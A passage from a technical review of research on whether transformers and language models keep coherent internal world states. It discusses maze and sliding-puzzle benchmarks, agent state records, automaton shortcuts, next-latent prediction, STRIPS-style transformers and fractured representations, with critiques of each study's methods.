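Emami and colleagues tested this by adding the full state after every action in the training plans. In Blocksworld, the share of goals reached fell from 97% to 75% for the random-walk model and from 100% to 92% for the optimal one. In Logistics, the random-walk model fell from 100% to 5%, although 97% of its plans were still valid. They attribute these drops to the longer training sequences. More data raised the average for the models trained on random plans to 97%. Adding the state didn't consistently improve the ranking of valid actions.

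For general-purpose models, a request to reason step by step can make a large difference. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, asked four models to find paths through mazes. The prompt described each maze either as a list of connected squares or as a grid of characters with "#" for walls. These are the percentages of correct paths in 5 × 5 mazes:

| Model | List, direct answer | List, step by step | Grid, direct answer | Grid, step by step |
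|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 86 | 34 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 74 | 16 | 30 |

In 9 × 9 mazes, Gemini's score with lists and step-by-step reasoning fell to 42%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models depend on the format and have no robust spatial world model.

The scoring makes that conclusion doubtful. A path counted as correct only if it matched the reference path exactly, even though the mazes had loops and several valid routes. The scores for character grids are also suspiciously similar. In 9 × 9 mazes, all four models scored between 10% and 14% with step-by-step reasoning, and in 5 × 5 mazes, Gemini scored the same with and without it. Something about the grid task or its scoring may have capped the results. The gain from reasoning with lists is more convincing because the mazes and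 the scoring stayed the same, but GPT-5-mini didn't improve.

In the maze study, Li and colleagues also asked each model the same question twice, with two other questions in between. Gemini and GPT-5-mini usually worked out the answer from scratch the second time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often referred back to its earlier work. Li and colleagues count the repetition against the models, but working out an answer twice isn't evidence that a model lacks a map of the maze.

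### When the written record goes wrong

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) compares an agent's written record of the state with the true state at every step. The agent uses one call to a language model to choose an action based on the record and another to update the record afterward. A third call checks the action but can't change it. The tasks involved moving objects between containers, finding a way through locked rooms, and running software tools in the right order.

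With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent completed every object-moving task at the smallest state size, 5, and none at 20 or above. Song and Cai examined failed runs near the point where success drops, for both Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In 71% to 78% of these runs, the record fell below half correct before the agent took its first invalid action. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step. The median gap between the two was two steps.

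The agent chooses its actions based on the record, so it isn't surprising that the record fails first. To test whether errors in the record cause the invalid actions, one could correct the record during a run and see whether the actions become valid again, much as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position.

Ordinary errors can also produce the sudden drop in success that Song and Cai compare to water boiling. If an agent needs 40 correct steps in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds in 67% of runs. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 1.5%. Song and Cai also chose the object-moving task for their main experiments partly because success had dropped sharply in a pilot. Their claim that stronger models fail later doesn't fit all of their results, since GPT-4o reached its limit at a state size of about 16 and the smaller GPT-4o mini at about 19.

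### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models are much better at long plans. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used a 4 × 4 board of numbered tiles with one blank space and, on some boards, up to three blocked squares. A model saw the starting board and the goal, and had to return the whole list of moves at once, without tools. The shortest solutions took 10 to 40 moves. The table covers 960 attempts per model:

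| Model | Legal plans | Goal reached | Shortest possible plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 83.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 56.0% | 0.8% |

Whether a move is legal in this puzzle depends only on the position of the blank. A model could lose track of every numbered tile and still never make an illegal move, so the first column gives little information about the weaker models. Reaching the goal requires every tile to end up in the right place. The top three models also reached the goal on every board whose shortest solution took 50 or 60 moves. Astra's plans for these boards averaged about 126 moves.

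Most of the models' plans were longer than necessary, but that is only weak evidence of incoherent state, because finding a shortest solution takes a lot of search even for a program that tracks the board perfectly. Cheng and Ling don't say whether the models could reason privately before answering. If so, the models may have written out the boards along the way, so the results don't show how much of the state was in their activations. High scores in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar game-like environments, are evidence that models perform well in new environments, but they don't measure internal coherence.

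Long sequences of updates remain difficult for language models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels by how a program changes its variables. The easiest level sets a value once, and the next replaces it with a new value. The third computes the new value from the old one, as in x = x + 5, and the hardest assigns variables each other's values, as in swapping x and y. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the two easier levels well. On the other two, accuracy fell steeply as the sequences got longer, to near zero on the hardest problems.

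When each new assignment simply replaces the value of x, a model only has to find the last one, and attention is good at that kind of lookup. After a long series of swaps, the last mention of x doesn't contain its value, so the model has to trace the swaps.

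## How training data and objectives shape the state a model learns

A transformer can track a long series of swaps or turns in more than one way, and next-token training doesn't favor keeping a running state. Whether the model learns a coherent state depends partly on what the training sequences contain and on any objectives used alongside next-token prediction.

### Shortcuts to an automaton's answer

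A recurrent network makes one update per token, so it processes T tokens in T sequential updates. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls a network a *shortcut* if it gives the same answers with far fewer than T layers. The paper proves that a depth proportional to the logarithm of T is enough for any finite automaton.

A transformer can treat each token as a function from states to states. On the five-position line, if the agent stays put when it walks into a wall, the token L sends positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, and R sends them to 2, 3, 4, 5, 5. The pair "L, R" therefore sends them to 2, 2, 3, 4, 5. One layer can combine neighboring tokens into pairs, the next can combine pairs into fours, and ten layers can cover 1,024 tokens. The network applies the combined function to the starting position only at the end. Its middle layers contain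 functions, so a probe for the agent's position might find nothing there.

Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. A transformer needs only two layers to track an agent's position on a line with walls, however long the line or the sequence. It finds the last time the agent was at a wall and adds up the moves since then. One layer is enough for parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s), because attention can count the 1s and the feedforward block can work out whether the count is odd. But if each token shuffles five objects, a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't track their order for sequences of every length. This limit assumes that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most complexity theorists believe.

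Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 automata, using 100-token sequences with the correct state as the target at every step. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind.

The shortcuts were brittle. A parity model trained on strings with about half 1s got worse as the share of 1s moved away from half. A model that relies on counting has to learn separately that 52 is even and 53 is odd, and it can't learn this for counts it never sees. Even among a million strings of 100 fair coin flips, the chance that any has 80 or more 1s is below 1 in 1,000. The true state is always either odd or even, and the model has seen both in training even when the count is new. Accuracy also dropped on longer strings. A recurrent network stayed perfect on both tests, and so did a transformer that learned to write out each intermediate state and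 attend mostly to recent tokens.

### What expert data leave out

Training sequences can also fail to reveal the rules. If the agent always starts at position 3, reads a destination, and takes the shortest route there, it visits only 11 of the 25 combinations of position and destination. Excluding "stay", it also uses only 6 of the 40 legal steps. A random walk can cover all the combinations and steps.

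More shortest routes wouldn't fill the gap. The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data:

q(next move | history) = p(next move | history)

The data give L a probability of zero for an agent at position 3 on its way to 5, where L is legal but unwise, and also for an agent at position 1, where L is illegal. A perfect predictor's outputs therefore don't distinguish the two cases. The network may still represent internally that L is possible at position 3, since its training data include routes to position 1. But if no shortest route uses a particular street, the network has little chance of learning where that street leads.

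Training on shortest routes also makes it less useful for the network to represent different histories as the same state. In this example, exactly one history leads to each combination of position and destination, so the network could memorize each history separately without having more to learn. Random walks reach the same combination in many ways, so a network that treats those histories alike has much less to learn. The effect is weaker for shortest routes in Manhattan, because rides to the same destination start in different places and then share streets.

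In tests by Vafa and colleagues, only the taxi and Othello models with random training data handled frequent detours. But random walks rarely include long rides that are still far from their destination, and the taxi model tends to lose track of its location on those rides. The Blocksworld planner trained on random walks never reached a goal in larger problems. It would make sense to train on a mixture of random data, which teach a model what actions are possible, and purposeful examples, which teach it how to reach a goal.

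### Belief states and next-latent prediction

Teoh and colleagues changed the objective instead of the data. Their method, *next-latent prediction* (NextLat), trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The internal state here is the final-layer vector at each token, hₜ. The aim is to make this vector a belief state, a summary that predicts the whole future as well as the full history does. Formally, bₜ is a belief state if, for every bounded function f of the future tokens,

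E[ f(future) | bₜ ] = E[ f(future) | x₁, …, xₜ ]

Teoh and colleagues prove that hₜ is a belief state if it meets two conditions:

- *Next-token consistency*: p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)
- *Transition consistency*: q(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, xₜ₊₁) = P(hₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ₊₁)

Here p is the transformer's output layer and q is a small extra network, the *dynamics model*. Under the second condition, the current vector and the next token are enough to determine the next vector, without using the history again.

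The proof works backward from the end of the sequence. The last vector only has to predict the final token, and the first condition guarantees that it can. Suppose that hₜ₊₁ is a belief state. From hₜ, the output layer gives the probability of each next token, and the dynamics model gives the hₜ₊₁ that would follow each one. Since hₜ₊₁ is enough to predict all later tokens, hₜ is too. Repeating this step shows that every vector in the sequence is a belief state.

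The line example shows why the first condition isn't enough. If the agent picks its legal moves at random, positions 2, 3 and 4 have identical next-token probabilities. A transformer could give all three the same final vector and recompute the position from earlier tokens at every step. That would violate the second condition, because L leads to position 1 from position 2 but not from 3 or 4, even though all three share a vector. So transition consistency rules out next-token coarsening, at least in the final layer.

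The theorem guarantees that the network keeps different states apart and updates them correctly, but not that it represents two histories of the same state alike. A vector that stored the entire history would satisfy both conditions, since the dynamics model could just append each new token. Any pressure to merge such histories has to come from something else, such as the limited size of the vector or the simplicity of the dynamics model.

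### One training step

A training step with NextLat goes as follows:

1. The transformer processes the whole sequence in parallel and produces a vector hₜ at every token.
2. The output layer turns each vector into next-token probabilities, which give the ordinary next-token loss.
3. The dynamics model takes each hₜ and the token that really came next, and predicts the next vector, ĥₜ₊₁.
4. A second loss measures the distance between ĥₜ₊₁ and the transformer's actual hₜ₊₁.
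5. A frozen copy of the output layer turns both vectors into token probabilities, and a third loss measures how much they differ.
6. The dynamics model continues from its own prediction with the following token, and steps 3 to 5 repeat up to a chosen horizon d.
7. The training procedure adds up the losses and updates the transformer and the dynamics model together.

The total is

L = L_token + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_KL

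where L_state and L_KL are averages over the d steps, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. L_KL is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. In step 4, the actual hₜ₊₁ counts as a fixed target. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by making its vectors easier to predict, for example by making them all similar. The losses still change the transformer, because their gradients flow back through the dynamics model into hₜ. At test time, the transformer runs without the dynamics model.

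Most of the benefit seems to come from predicting the vector (L_state). On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, the model solved 33.1% of problems after ordinary training. With a horizon of one step, adding only L_KL raised this to 38.2%, adding only L_state raised it to 50.7%, and adding both raised it to 54.8%.

### Retraining on the taxi routes

Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on the random walks through Manhattan with four objectives. Two were next-token prediction and NextLat. The third, *multi-token prediction*, uses extra output modules to predict several upcoming tokens, and the fourth is a *joint* version that predicts each upcoming token from the ones before it. They trained every model for six passes over the data and used a horizon of eight for every objective except next-token prediction.

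| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

(The detours replaced the model's choice 75% of the time.)

*Effective rank* estimates how many dimensions the activations really use. It comes from the singular values σᵢ of a matrix of activations, which measure how far the activations extend in each direction:

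effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

If the activations extend equally in 50 directions and not at all in others, the effective rank is 50.

NextLat has the best or joint best score in every column, and the map reconstructed from its routes has only scattered, mostly local false streets. Multi-token prediction handles detours equally well and has nearly as low a rank, but it doesn't improve compression. Predicting further ahead may therefore be enough to explain the robustness to detours, and NextLat mainly adds a rise in compression from 0.65 to 0.71. A low rank isn't good in itself, since a network that produced the same state for every input would have the lowest rank.

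The new next-token model also beats the original random-walk model, scoring 0.65 against 0.50 on compression and 85% against 74% on detours. NextLat can't explain this difference because both models have the same objective. The extra passes over the data probably helped, but Teoh and colleagues also used a much smaller model (88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion) and only tested trips whose shortest route was at most 50 moves, compared with 100 in the original.

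The shorter trips alone should raise the compression score, because the score falls as distance to the destination grows. Beckmann and colleagues found a correlation of −0.957 between this score and the rate of illegal moves across seven distance bands. NextLat's higher score could likewise mean that the model makes fewer mistakes late in a ride, rather than that it represents two histories more similarly.

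The fair test of the objective is to compare models within the table, where NextLat scores better by 0.06 on compression and by 10 percentage points on detours. The paper gives no error margins, but the detour results are all whole percentages, which suggests that each model was tested on about 100 routes. If so, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points.

Teoh and colleagues didn't examine how NextLat arranges its vectors. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which uses another modified training objective on the shortest-path taxi data, includes a more direct measure: the average cosine similarity between the final-layer vectors after two paths that reach the same intersection with the same destination. This average is informative only when compared with the average for pairs that reach different intersections,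 because a network could also make all of its vectors similar.

### Planning, longer sequences and ordinary text

NextLat's clearest gain is on a small planning task called *path-star*, which uses a graph with several arms extending from a center. The model sees a shuffled list of the graph's connections, along with the center and the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the center to that end. The only hard choice is which arm to enter. After that, the model can find each next point by looking up the previous one in the list.

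In ordinary training, the model always sees the correct path so far, so it can learn the lookup and predict nearly every token correctly while still guessing the first step, which is the hard part. With five arms, guessing would solve about 20% of the graphs. After training on 200,000 examples, NextLat solved close to 100% on three kinds of graph, the largest with seven arms. Its horizon reached from the center to the end of the arm, so the training signal for the first step could include the destination.

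In a more direct test of updates, Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with NextLat on sequences of 12 tokens, where each token shuffled five objects. The shallow transformer failed on longer sequences, as the theory of shortcuts would suggest. But when they started the dynamics model from the transformer's first vector and ran it alone, one token at a time, it was over 95% accurate on sequences of 36 tokens. The dynamics model had therefore learned a reusable update rule, even though the transformer it learned from couldn't apply the rule for that long.

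The gains on ordinary text were small. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, averaged 59.21% on eight benchmarks with NextLat and 58.82% without it. With a horizon of one instead of two, NextLat scored 58.79%. It was also slightly worse at predicting the next token, with a perplexity of 10.88 compared with 10.52 (lower is better). The practical benefit was that text generation was up to 3.3 times faster, because the dynamics model can draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once.

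### Action rules that a planner can use

Another option is to change the architecture. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, wanted transformers from which they could extract rules that an ordinary planning program could use. STRIPS is a standard planning language in which a state is a set of true facts. Each action is defined by the facts it requires (its preconditions), the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. On the line, "move from 4 to 3" requires "at 4", then makes "at 4" false and "at 3" true.

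In such a world, you can check an action without tracking the full state. For each precondition, find the most recent earlier action that affected that fact and see whether it made the fact true or false. Ordinary attention spreads its weight over all matching tokens. The researchers used *stick-breaking attention*, which favors the latest match:

weight(i, j) = s(i, j) × Π (1 − s(i, k)), over all k between j and i

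Here s(i, j) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well earlier action j matches what action i needs. If a later action k matches perfectly, the factor 1 − s(i, k) is zero and action j gets no weight. The model still looks up earlier actions instead of keeping a running state, but the lookup doesn't depend on a count that grows with the sequence.

The *STRIPS Transformer* has one attention head per fact, and its parameters directly represent preconditions and effects. The *Stick-Breaking Transformer* is an ordinary transformer with stick-breaking attention and no position information. Both were trained on 100,000 random sequences per domain, with an equal mix of valid and invalid actions, each labeled. The labels let the model learn which actions are impossible, whereas with expert data it has to guess from their absence.

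The table gives the percentage of sequences in which a model classified every action correctly. The test sequences had up to 200 actions, compared with 50 in training, except in the maze, where the limits were 400 and 200. The last two columns are ordinary transformers with different ways of encoding position:

| Domain | Stick-breaking | Rotary positions | Sinusoidal positions |
|---|---|---|---|
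| Blocksworld | 99.8 | 36.3 | 23.7 |
| Ferry | 99.9 | 53.0 | 25.8 |
| Sliding puzzle | 99.7 | 40.2 | 25.3 |
| Maze | 95.8 | 57.8 | 51.0 |
| Logistics | 98.7 | 41.2 | 28.1 |

The test sequences varied evenly in length from zero actions to the limit, so a quarter of them, or half in the maze, were no longer than those in training. The sinusoidal transformer's scores are close to these fractions, so it probably got nearly all of these shorter sequences right and nearly all the longer ones wrong.

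To extract the rules, Núñez-Molina and colleagues queried the trained model after each action about which facts were true. They counted a fact as a precondition of an action if it held before that action at least 95% of the time, and they took the most common changes as the action's effects. Using these rules, a standard planner solved every test problem in four domains and 98% of those in the maze.

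Extracting the rules also worked with the ordinary transformers, as long as the researchers used short sequences, and those rules supported planning just as well. So the special attention mattered for keeping track over long sequences, but it wasn't necessary for learning the rules. Taking the most common answer over many sequences also removes occasional errors, and the planner does the search that the network would otherwise have to do.

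The STRIPS Transformer has more built-in structure than the Stick-Breaking Transformer and can represent the correct rules exactly, but it was harder to train and performed worse. With eight blocks and freely chosen starting states, the rules it learned solved 53% of planning problems on average, compared with 100% for the Stick-Breaking Transformer.

The method also provides more information about the state than next-token training. Special tokens describe the starting facts, and others at the end test whether each fact is true. The Stick-Breaking Transformer needs such a test for every fact in the world. Because the sequences vary in length, this amounts to training on labeled states at many points. It's a good approach when someone already knows the relevant facts, but it doesn't solve the problem of discovering them.

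### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that the usual way of training produces disorderly internal representations even when the outputs are perfect. Their *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis is that networks trained toward a fixed objective tend to split one concept into several unrelated mechanisms (fracture) and let things that should be independent affect each other (entanglement).

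Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color. On the website Picbreeder, visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked, and the site bred new networks from the ones that drew them. One line of networks ended in a picture of a skull. The researchers then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, by gradient descent until it drew practically the same skull.

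Every neuron in such a network also produces a picture, so the researchers could see how each network builds its output. Left-right symmetry appears early in the bred network and persists through the layers, but in the trained one it appears only at the output. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, some opened the mouth or closed an eye, whereas every weight they varied in the trained network distorted the picture in a meaningless way. The trained network still looked disorganized when they viewed it along different directions. Two other pictures gave similar results.

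This shows that the same outputs can come from very different internal representations, but it's weaker evidence about what causes the difference. People, who tend to like symmetry, had selected the bred networks over many generations. The trained network had only one skull to learn from, so a general rule about skulls would have helped it little. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent alone, and cite earlier work in which evolved networks became bloated when they had to match a target picture.

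Their evidence from language models is mostly anecdotal. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong all three times. That could mean it had separate mechanisms for adding different things, or one unreliable mechanism that some words disrupted. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but we can't tell from its outputs whether it had one general procedure or just more special cases.

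Unlike these small networks, transformers use the same weights at every token position and train on many examples of each rule, which should encourage reuse. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a different architecture or more data might reduce the problem. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) offers some evidence that transformers represent independent things separately. It trains them on sequences from sources with several hidden parts and tests whether the activations represent each part separately or every combination jointly. In one case, the joint version would need 242 dimensions and the separate version only 10. (Five parts with three states each would give these numbers, since 3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10.) The transformers favored the separate version. But representing a part separately doesn't guarantee that the model computes it with a single mechanism, because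 several different mechanisms could write to the same direction.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that collections of special-case rules may explain the taxi models' incoherent maps. Later evidence counts against this for the random-walk model, since one direction per intersection works across very different rides. The shortest-path models fit the hypothesis better, because they contain a lot of information about the taxi's position but rarely in one consistent form. All of these models were trained by gradient descent to predict the next token, so the difference between them probably has more to do with the routes in their training data.
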